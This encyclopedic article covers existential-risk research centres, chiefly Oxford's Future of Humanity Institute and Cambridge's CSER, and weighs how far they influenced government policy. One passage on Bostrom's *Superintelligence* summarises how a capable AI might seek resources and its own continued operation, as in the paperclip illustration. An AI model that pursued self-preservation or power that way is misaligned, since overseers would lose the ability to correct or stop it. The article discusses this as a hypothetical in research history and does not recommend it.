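# Existential-risk research centres and their influence on the governance of technology

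## What these centres are and how their influence is judged

Existential-risk research centres are university centres, or institutes that grew out of them, whose stated purpose is to study and reduce the risk of human extinction or worldwide catastrophe. Oxford opened the first, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2005, and Cambridge opened the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Their researchers come from philosophy, the natural sciences and the social sciences, and study dangers including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change. They also give evidence to parliaments, advise officials and propose new institutions. Universities and supporters credit them with changing policy. How much of that credit they have earned is harder to say and depends on what counts as evidence.

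### Existential, catastrophic and extreme risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term. His paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, whether one person, a locality or country, or all of humanity. Intensity is how badly it harms them. People can recover from endurable harms but not from terminal ones. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

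A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article from Cambridge, acknowledges that the term has no single crisp definition. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom classes it as endurable rather than existential because the survivors could eventually rebuild. He counts an all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody can be sure humanity would recover from it.

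Officials more often meet a third term, extreme risk, which usually means a low-probability event of very high impact and covers both of the others. A House of Lords committee on risk planning, which sat in 2020 and 2021, began its questions to witnesses by asking what they understood by the term. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues answered for CSER in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which counts global catastrophic and existential risks as extreme risks. The committee's final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, applies the term to pandemics, to space weather that knocks out satellite navigation and power supplies for weeks, and to attacks on critical infrastructure. These need not threaten the survival of the species. The broader term helps researchers engage departments that plan for floods and blackouts, but it is less precise, because officials can agree to prepare for extreme risks without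 agreeing to anything about extinction.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition is so strict that worldwide suffering can fail to meet it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that the field's dominant approach measures the loss by a contested set of ethical values. The centres have still built on the definition, partly because Bostrom attached an argument about government to it. He wrote that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe leaves no one to learn from the error. Protection against it is a global public good because everyone benefits, whoever pays, so markets are likely to supply too little of it. Future generations would bear much of the loss, and how much that should count depends on how far one discounts benefits to them.

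If the argument is right, the centres have good reason to seek out governments. The argument also makes their work hard to assess, since no one can count the extinctions that did not happen. The first atomic test, one of Bostrom's examples, illustrates the difficulty. Some people feared at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk because he defines risk by what people knew when they had to decide. Evaluators can only look at intermediate effects of the research, such as a new committee, a changed definition or a clause in a regulation.

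### From the atomic scientists to the present centres

Scientists organised against threats to humanity well before anyone founded a centre to study them. Former members of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1955 the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein, warned that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the threat of armed conflict. These efforts dealt mainly with nuclear weapons and drew much of their authority from physicists who knew the weapons at first hand.

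Nick Bostrom published *Existential risks* in March 2002, while he was at Yale. The paper grouped nuclear war with engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind), defining a field by the size of the possible loss instead of its cause. In 2005 he became director of Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute. In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

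Many of the groups that came next worked only on AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists eight that appeared between December 2014 and November 2017. They include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in August 2016, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened that October as a spin-off from CSER with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Both are only partly existential-risk centres, since they study one technology and many of its ordinary effects. CSER staff also advised on global-risk projects at the Australian National University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Warwick.

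The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER founded the field. Oxford closed the institute in 2024. As of October 2026, CSER is still operating, as is the Leverhulme centre, whose executive director is now Rachel Adams. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the Oxford institute and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit.

Readers of policy documents easily confuse the centres with other kinds of organisation in the same field. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that writes mainly for ministers and officials. The Future of Life Institute, based in Boston, does research but is better known for public outreach, and it has coordinated several of the field's open letters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the AI systems that much of the research is about. People move between these organisations and the centres, or belong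 to two at once. Toby Ord and Angus Mercer wrote *Future Proof* (2021) for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience while Ord was a senior research fellow at the Oxford institute and Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, was an affiliate of CSER. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. A success for "the field" may therefore owe little to a university centre, and a centre may have contributed to work that bears another organisation's name.

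### What the centres offer, and how it reaches a decision

The centres do technical research, for instance on how to make an AI system safe, but much of their other output consists of concepts and classifications. In 2018, for example, Shahar Avin of CSER and five co-authors published a scheme for classifying global catastrophic risks. The centres also do foresight work. Where data are scarce, CSER uses structured expert elicitation, which collects and combines expert judgements while trying to limit the experts' biases. In 2017 its researchers drew on about thirty American and European specialists to identify twenty emerging issues in biological engineering.

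The centres also design institutions and bring people together. In 2019 the Global Challenges Foundation, a philanthropic body, commissioned two reports from CSER on how the world currently governs catastrophic risks. *Existential Risk*, an account of CSER's effects that the University of Cambridge wrote for a national research assessment, reports that by about 2021 CSER had organised two international conferences and more than 35 workshops, and had received over 60 visitors. Such meetings can lead to research and then to proposals. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a special issue of the journal *Futures* that grew out of the first of those conferences. One paper in the issue recommended a parliamentary group for future generations. Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student, wrote it with others under the supervision of CSER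 researchers. This is also how such centres train students, who learn the field by drafting proposals that members of parliament might take up.

Ideas reach decisions in several ways. Officials may adopt a term, and with it a way of dividing up the problem. Written evidence is the most visible route, because it leaves a dated text. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) answered a Cabinet Office consultation on a national resilience strategy in September 2021. Its title keeps the term "existential risk", which suggests that the centres do not always soften their language for officials. A paper on the same strategy by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, uses the milder "extreme risks". It also names CSER among the experts who, it says, make Britain a natural leader in the subject,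 and a centre that advises a government to build up expertise has an interest in that advice.

Private meetings leave less evidence of influence. CSER staff attended invitation-only conferences in November 2018 at Ditchley Park, on deterrence, and at Wilton Park, on biological threats, but guest lists give little evidence of who persuaded whom. Researchers sometimes help write a bill or a set of rules, which is easier to check. They may also bring ideas into government by advising officials or taking a public post. According to his biography in *Future Proof*, Ord has advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science.

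In practice the routes overlap. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported on its website that two of its staff gave oral evidence to the Lords inquiry into risk planning and that Avin led a joint written submission. It also reported that Rees and the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, who both have ties to the centre, sat on the committee. This put the centre in a strong position to influence the committee's report, but it also makes the report harder to interpret, because people connected to the centre both gave evidence and helped assess it.

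### Epistemic communities and five conditions for influence

Political scientists have studied expert groups of this kind for decades. Haas (1992), in the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, called them epistemic communities, meaning networks of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Members share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for valid knowledge, and a policy aim. One well-known case from that issue is the American arms-control experts whose ideas helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

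In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) distinguishes an epistemic community from a lobby by the origin of its aims, which have to follow from its members' expertise. If officials come to think that the aims come from somewhere else, the experts lose their authority.

Cross also gathered findings from eleven earlier works on when such groups persuade governments, and sorted them under five headings. Belfield then asked how far each condition held for people working on AI. The table lists the conditions and his answers.

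| Condition | What the earlier studies found | The AI community in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertain and salient issue | Experts persuade more easily when a problem is new or complex, or when decision-makers are unhappy with past policy | Met, though the sense of crisis may fade |
| Access to decision-makers | Experts need to reach the top people and to anticipate what other actors want | Met, in both companies and governments |
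| Compatible data and norms | Respected figures help, as do aims that fit the norms of existing institutions | Largely met: figures exist on bias and error rates, but not on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
| An early or technocratic phase | Experts do better at setting the terms of a debate than at settling the final decision | Met around 2015; harder as positions become fixed |
| Credibility and cohesion | High professional standing helps, as do rivals who are less united or less sure of their aims | Met on taking the risks seriously; in doubt on work for the military |

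The five conditions are useful for judging individual cases, but they describe when persuasion is likely, and a group may meet all of them and still fail. Belfield acknowledges that AI researchers had not obtained an international ban on autonomous weapons, although he judged most of the conditions favourable. His "AI community" is also very broad, including corporate engineers, professors, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers. Many of them could threaten to leave their employers, and he attributes part of their success to that bargaining power, which a university centre lacks. Belfield worked at CSER and took part in its dealings with Parliament, so his paper is partly a participant's view.

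The condition on data is probably the hardest for the centres to meet. The figures Belfield mentions come from AI systems already in use. No comparable record exists for human extinction, and even careful expert elicitation produces organised opinion rather than data. The centres will probably do better where they can link a long-term worry to something officials already measure or have recently lived through, such as a pandemic.

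Cross also reviews scholars' doubts about the concept. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that studies take the experts' access to power for granted and overstate their influence; Krebs added that members may be pursuing their own professional interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop held that experts get their way by joining political coalitions and bargaining, as everyone else does. Cross replies that influence varies in degree, and that a community's internal cohesion largely explains how much it has.

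The objection about bargaining is partly right here. Belfield calls his subject activism, and the Cambridge account credits CSER's achievements to its "research and lobbying activity". A group can lobby for conclusions that its research supports, so the word "lobbying" does not by itself disqualify CSER as an epistemic community. But one should ask in each case whether officials were influenced by the evidence or by well-placed allies.

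### The REF case study and the problem of credit

The Cambridge account is an impact case study, which universities submit to the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) to describe the effects of their research outside academia. The REF assesses university research and helps decide how much public funding each institution receives. Cambridge entered CSER under philosophy in the 2021 round. The suggested length for describing the effects is about 750 words, and universities are asked to provide corroborating sources.

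The university that stands to gain writes the document, so it has a motive to claim a great deal, and the limited space gives the drafters little reason to describe what other people contributed. The claims may still be true, and an assessor can ask for the supporting material, but the text is closer to a grant application than to a history. For example, it says that CSER had a significant effect on policy in the UK and abroad and changed international norms on the publication of AI research. *Existential risk*, a page on the University of Cambridge's website, repeats both claims almost word for word, though it leaves out the reference to lobbying. Because the page comes from the same university, it is not independent evidence for the claims.

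The case study lists twelve items of corroboration, which vary considerably in strength. Six are testimonials. Two are CSER's own writings, one a pair of reports for the Global Challenges Foundation and the other a copy of its advice to the European Commission on AI. The copy proves that CSER sent the advice, but not that the Commission acted on it. Another item is a set of web pages about conferences, which show attendance. The remaining three are outside documents. These include reports from the House of Lords and from a programme led by two US government departments, and the reports cite CSER's work in footnotes. A citation is better evidence than attendance because it shows that the drafters knew the work, but a committee may cite a report for a definition and ignore its recommendations.

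The testimonials need particular care. One comes from the coordinator of a parliamentary group, who wrote that the group would not exist without CSER's research. The coordinator knew the events well but was not independent, having belonged to the group's secretariat, which CSER had hosted in its first year. Unsolicited statements carry more weight. In the House of Lords debate recorded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe described the risk-planning report under discussion as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Lord Rees. She had no part in CSER's bid for research funding. Still, ministers routinely pay compliments in such debates, and she praised Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, without mentioning the centre he helped to found.

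Cross recommends case studies, interviews and process-tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step. For a centre to be credited with influencing a decision, its research should have come first, and the decision should not have been under way already. The later text should also contain something distinctive from the research. The phrase "extreme risk" in a government paper is weak evidence, because the Lords committee used it in its own call for evidence. Someone who took part, preferably someone with nothing to gain, should be able to say how the idea reached the decision-makers. Other possible causes also have to be considered. The Lords committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses during a pandemic that had already convinced many people that Britain was badly prepared, so no single submission can be given all the credit.

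A claim about the Vatican shows how the checks work. According to the case study, the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER, co-organised a workshop with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in May 2014 and afterwards urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. Dasgupta was one of the four corresponding authors of a Vatican report that followed in April 2015. The encyclical *Laudato si'* came out in May, and the case study says the report "partly informed" it.

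The order of events fits the claim. The textual evidence is weaker, since the case study cites the whole encyclical as corroboration rather than a specific passage. It also cites no witness for the conversation with the Pope. A draft of the encyclical from before May 2014 would help settle the matter by showing whether climate change was already in it. Even if Dasgupta's influence was considerable, CSER's may not have been. He had held a Cambridge post since 1992, twenty years before the centre opened, and the Academy would probably have listened to him without it.

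## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

The Future of Humanity Institute, the first of the centres, belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and studied humanity's greatest opportunities as well as its dangers. It opened with three years of funding and ran for nearly nineteen years. Its researchers gave evidence to Parliament, wrote for the British government's chief scientific adviser and helped draft proposals for Finland's foreign ministry.

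Most of what outsiders know about the institute comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. For *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), the journalist Tom Ough interviewed critics as well as admirers, but he too relied mainly on former staff.

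### How philosophers came to advise governments

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for Nick Bostrom's institute. Staff like to tell how Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

The institute's early work had little to do with government. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the staff delivered what the grant required while keeping time for questions they cared about more. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book on the subject, with chapters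 on dangers ranging from asteroid impacts to totalitarianism.

Martin's money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which also pushed the institute towards policy. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the school wanted researchers to answer the question "so what?" and helped its institutes reach policymakers abroad. Bostrom's researchers had time for such work because they did not have to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. The institute later ran the Global Priorities Project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit from the movement of that name. The project studied how to set policy priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks.

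In the years just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff. Sandberg names eight people from the institute whom the UK Parliament invited to present their work, among them Bostrom, Toby Ord and Allan Dafoe, who led the team that became GovAI. Dafoe also addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. During the pandemic, institute researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which supplied analysis to officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated in *Science* how well government measures had worked against the virus.

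Invitations and user numbers are good evidence of access, but determining whether that access changed anything requires tracing particular ideas into particular documents.

### Four ideas and where they went

Bostrom had defined existential risk before the institute existed. In *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013), he improved the classification of such risks and derived from it a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Few departments could apply this rule, because it gives great weight to people who may never be born.

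A more practical finding from the institute was that the risk of extinction comes mostly from human activity. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to estimate an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would wipe out humanity. A simplified calculation illustrates the reasoning. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore probably far below 1 per cent a century. One weakness of the calculation is that nobody would be here to do it if humanity had died out, and the institute's researchers spent years working out how to correct for that kind of bias. If the researchers are right, a government worried about extinction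 should give weapons and new technologies priority over natural hazards such as volcanoes.

Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand also warned in 2010 that the chance of a mistake in a risk assessment can be much larger than the estimated risk. Suppose that physicists put the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the planet at one in a billion, and that one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error. Officials then learn little from the one-in-a-billion figure, because most of the remaining risk lies in the cases where the analysis is wrong. The three applied this reasoning to earlier studies of accelerators, found them somewhat flawed and suggested improvements.

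The term "existential risk" reached a British government publication in 2014, when the annual report of the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, included a chapter by Nick Beckstead and Ord called "Managing existential risk from emerging technologies". Its inclusion shows that the adviser's office thought the subject worth publishing. But because the institute's researchers wrote the chapter, it is weaker evidence of influence than the same phrase would be in a text by officials.

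Information hazards are true information that could cause harm if it spread. Bostrom published a typology of them in 2011, and in 2019 Gregory Lewis and others applied the idea to biotechnology, where a paper that helps vaccine makers may also help someone build a weapon. The institute also contributed an argument about who should decide on publication. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg considered cases in which a single actor can bring about a result for everyone. For example, ten laboratories might each be able to publish a dangerous method when publication would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 minus 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 40 per cent. The likelihood of a bad outcome rises with the number of people free to act, even if they all mean well.

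The three recommended that actors in this position defer to the group or, better, that someone build an institution to coordinate them. A research funder or regulator could cite this to argue for joint review before publication, but there is little evidence that governments did so. Sandberg reports that colleagues advised other organisations on their information-hazard policies and took part in meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention, but he cites no official document that adopted the term. The idea probably influenced researchers' own habits more than government policy, and some who held it worked on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

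*Superintelligence* began as a chapter of a book about existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter outgrew the book, and he published it separately in 2014. It builds on two claims from the institute's earlier work. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which predates the book, is a machine that pursues the goal of making paperclips until it has turned the Earth into paperclip factories.

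Officials could conclude from this that an AI system might do great damage without anyone intending it, and that safety work has to be done before the system is built. A companion paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave them a reason to coordinate. In its model, teams race to build a powerful AI, and each has an incentive to cut back on safety when the winner takes everything.

The book led to a public appearance by Bostrom at the United Nations in October 2015. Sandberg writes that the UN invited him to address the 70th General Assembly, while Ough says that he briefed a UN committee. They may well be describing the same event, though Ough claims less. Sandberg's report also includes a photograph, captioned 2024, of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The photograph is not evidence that Bostrom shaped the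 law.

The book's more obvious readers were in technology companies. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. The book may also have had an effect Bostrom did not want. Ough raises the possibility that executives such as Altman would have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. When asked about the institute's overall effect, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

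Some specialists disputed the book's picture of AI. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer at the institute, argued in 2019 that companies would more likely build many specialised AI services than one machine with its own goals. Seth Baum, of the think tank GCRI, told Ough that the paperclip story belonged to an outdated style of forecast, but he thought it harsh to call it a mistake and said the technology might still develop that way. AI agents that carry out long tasks have since made the older picture harder to dismiss, but a government that planned only for a single runaway machine would leave other dangers unaddressed.

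Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, about two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. Ord argues that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom, and that this gap puts its future at increasing risk. Politicians can use this argument more easily than one based on expected value, because it fits into one sentence and does not require a view about the trillions of people who might yet be born.

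Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in his 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly, according to both Sandberg and Ough. That year the Paymaster General also spoke favourably of *Future Proof*, the resilience report that Ord co-wrote. Sandberg concludes that *The Precipice* influenced policy in Britain and at the UN, where Ord advised the Secretary-General's office. Johnson's quotation supports a weaker claim, since it committed nobody to a budget or a law. It shows that someone in Downing Street knew of Ord's work and expected heads of government to take it seriously, which would have been unlikely in 2005.

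### The report for Finland's foreign ministry

The institute's work with Finland is easier to examine, because the Finnish foreign ministry funded it and the text names specific measures. Farquhar and Halstead (2017) published *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Stefan Schubert, Haydn Belfield and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, under the name of the Global Priorities Project. The ministry also advised on the project.

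The authors drew on three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki. At one of them, in February 2016, twenty academics and policymakers from five countries met in Oxford for two days. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that they produced more than 140 possible objectives for the next five to ten years and then rated them for impact and for tractability. Three came out on top:

- side-events on existential risk at gatherings such as the World Economic Forum in Davos
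- a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies
- international scenario planning for engineered pandemics.

The participants tended to prefer measures that would build up research and awareness over measures that would reduce a risk directly. A proposal to persuade a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser scored lower. The institute acknowledged that this preference might reflect the participants' expertise, a reasonable concern because researchers had helped to rank proposals for research. Several Finnish government agencies took part in a full-day workshop in Helsinki. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, meetings followed at the Office of the President and with officials in policy planning and arms control.

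The finished text keeps the word "existential" but introduces it through the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which diplomats already knew. It argues that the duty to future generations behind the agreement extends to other dangers. It then gives officials figures to work with. On one model, a nuclear war with 4,000 weapons would lower global temperatures by about 8°C and make it impossible to grow food for four or five years. On a medium-high path of greenhouse gas emissions, two economists had put the chance of eventual warming of 6°C at around 10 per cent, and of 10°C at around 3 per cent. The text stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain.

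They make three recommendations, which they chose from more than 100 proposals with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. One is to develop rules for research on solar radiation management, because they thought the lack of agreed norms might be holding back safe research. The technique would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It could work quickly and cheaply, but a country could start it alone, and if a programme that had built up a thick layer of particles suddenly stopped for more than a few months, temperatures would rise rapidly.

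The paper also recommends planning and rehearsing internationally for severe engineered pandemics. It considers a natural disease very unlikely to cause human extinction. Scientists attribute only 31 of the 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500 to infectious disease. A germ that kills its hosts too fast has trouble spreading, but someone designing a pathogen might get round that limit. Most existing exercises dealt with modest outbreaks inside one country. The paper's remaining proposal is to build international support for reducing existential risk. The options it discusses include a formal declaration, training courses, political representation for future generations and a UN office for existential risk reduction.

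Of the three favourites from the Oxford workshop, only the pandemic exercises became a separate recommendation. Artificial intelligence has its own heading in the survey of risks, but no recommendation is specifically about it, even though *Superintelligence* had made the institute famous for that subject. Perhaps it seemed that diplomats could do little about AI in 2017, or that the Finns had more use for other topics.

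The proposals' effects are harder to trace. The report was launched at the Finnish Embassy in London, according to an Oxford announcement reposted by carbondioxide-removal.eu as *Oxford University* (2017). The University of Oxford's own news release highlighted the call for a declaration of present generations' responsibilities to the future. John Halstead told the student newspaper Cherwell, in *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017), that the aim was to suggest what diplomats could do. Seven years later, Sandberg listed the report among the institute's practical policy work but named no measure that followed from it. The pandemic recommendation looks prescient after 2020, but that does not show that it changed how governments prepare for pandemics.

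Credit for starting the project is also disputed. Cambridge claims in its impact case study that CSER inspired Finland to commission the report, but the Oxford accounts do not mention this. Farquhar and colleagues thank the ministry for making the project possible, and the Future of Humanity Institute describes their report as a product of its joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sandberg credits a workshop organised by the Global Priorities Project and the ministry, in which the institute took part.

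The Oxford group had some contact with CSER. The report's acknowledgements list Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, among more than fifty names, and Belfield later worked there. But the two men were thanked for comments, and comments on a draft do not explain why a ministry decided to pay for the report. Both accounts could be true, since a Finnish diplomat might have encountered CSER's ideas first and then gone to Oxford for the work. A ministry letter or memo from before the first workshop could settle the question. On the evidence available, the Oxford group deserves the credit for writing the report, and the claim that CSER helped prompt it is uncorroborated.

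### Where the staff went

Bostrom offered most people contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent received an extension. People therefore left steadily for other places well before the institute closed. The table lists some of those whose later work Sandberg or Ough describes.

| Person | At the institute | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator | Founding executive director of CSER in Cambridge |
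| Allan Dafoe | Head of the AI governance team from 2017 | Team left in 2021 as GovAI |
| Jan Leike | AI safety research | Head of alignment at OpenAI, then a post at Anthropic |
| Katja Grace | Surveys of AI researchers | AI Impacts, which collects expert views on AI |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety research | Co-founder of a start-up that works on safe AI |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | Forethought, an Oxford non-profit, and the Oxford Martin School |
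| Anders Sandberg | Human enhancement, existential risk | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm |

The researchers who left the institute for companies may have mattered more than any of its reports. Two of them, Leike and Paul Christiano, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough writes that every major large language model now depends on it. The institute can claim part of the credit for bringing such researchers into AI safety early, but they did this work after they had left.

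The route into government is less well documented. Sandberg says that several junior researchers went on secondment to advise on technology policy, and Ough counts dozens of former staff in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Neither says who the secondees were or which decisions they worked on. The omission is understandable, since civil servants seldom publicise their part in a policy, but it makes what may be the institute's strongest route to policy almost impossible to check from outside.

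### Sandberg's verdict and its critics

Sandberg thinks the institute's greatest strength was patience. It took up neglected subjects, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and handed them over once others had joined in. He argues that long-term money with few conditions is worth more for this purpose than large grants. He also values the institute's mix of disciplines and its administrators' understanding of the research. He says that on many topics the institute was one of several early actors, and that outside associates often did most of the work to build the field.

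The failures he lists are all organisational. The institute invested too little in university politics, repeatedly misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of Oxford, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had grown large. He includes no comparable section on research that turned out to be wrong or advice that governments should have ignored.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thinks it is a mistake to treat AI, disease and climate as separate existential risks, because the same institutions and incentives produce many such risks. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes new animal diseases more likely to reach humans, while the field puts its effort into better protective equipment. People on the institute's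 side usually replied that looking for deeper causes is legitimate but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small group. That defends the choice of topics reasonably well but does not address the quality of the research. Baum took the opposite view from Cremer on quality, saying that the institute had backed up its prominence with significant research.

### The closure

From 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute described these events, which are not disputed, in a farewell statement on its website, and attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Four days before closing, it deposited Sandberg's history in the university's archive.

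Sandberg writes more bluntly of a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Delay could also affect the advice governments received. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting work on COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world to warn of a second wave. He was offered money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he needed to hire software engineers from outside, and the expansion never happened.

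Oxford has said much less. In a brief statement, the university said that it regularly reviews how best to organise research and had decided after such a review to close the institute. It praised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university sent him the same statement. Bostrom told him that the university had privately given a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this.

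Some of the institute's own people thought it shared the blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small, such as using Gmail when the university required Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. Ough relates in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that staff also left the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. The institute caused more serious irritation when it asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there.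 Bostrom thought it was well meant and estimated that it had set the institute back by about a year.

The faculty's side remains the least known. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, whose article appeared in a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy. Former staff believe the freeze was meant to throttle them, and they may be right, but they are inferring other people's motives. The faculty could also have had an ordinary worry, because the institute had grown larger than the faculty itself and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

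In January 2023 a scandal about Bostrom made matters worse. In 1996, aged 23, he had written to an internet mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He also used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. Émile Torres, a writer who was a critic and former supporter of longtermism, found the email. When Bostrom learned that it was about to become public, he released it himself with an apology in which he completely repudiated it. He blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some differences in cognitive capacity, and said that whether genes also played a part was outside his expertise.

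Many readers thought that this left open the question Bostrom should have answered. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had roots in eugenics, and one former colleague called the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated. During the suspension he could not contact his staff. They wanted to know whether the institute had a future, but the university would discuss that only with him, as director. In August 2023 a university representative told him that the investigators did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere, and he returned to work.

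The email cannot explain the freeze, which started more than two years before the email became public. It might have influenced the decision of late 2023, which came only months after the investigation ended. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the two were unconnected, but no public document from Oxford confirms this. By then the institute had already shrunk badly, and in June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in late 2022 had also removed a hoped-for source of money and embarrassed people close to effective altruism. Ord told colleagues at a farewell gathering that the closure had been overdetermined, which seems the most plausible explanation.

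### Whether a university is the right home

Bostrom concluded that he should have ended the institute in 2019 or 2020, when the restrictions began to multiply. GovAI left the university to escape the faculty's rules, and Sandberg considers it a great success. Its history suggests that researchers can work for governments without a university once they have a reputation. But a university can help them earn that reputation. In 2008, ministers and journalists listened to a handful of unknown researchers partly because they came from Oxford. Senior staff understood this, and their attachment to the name was one reason they hesitated when they discussed leaving.

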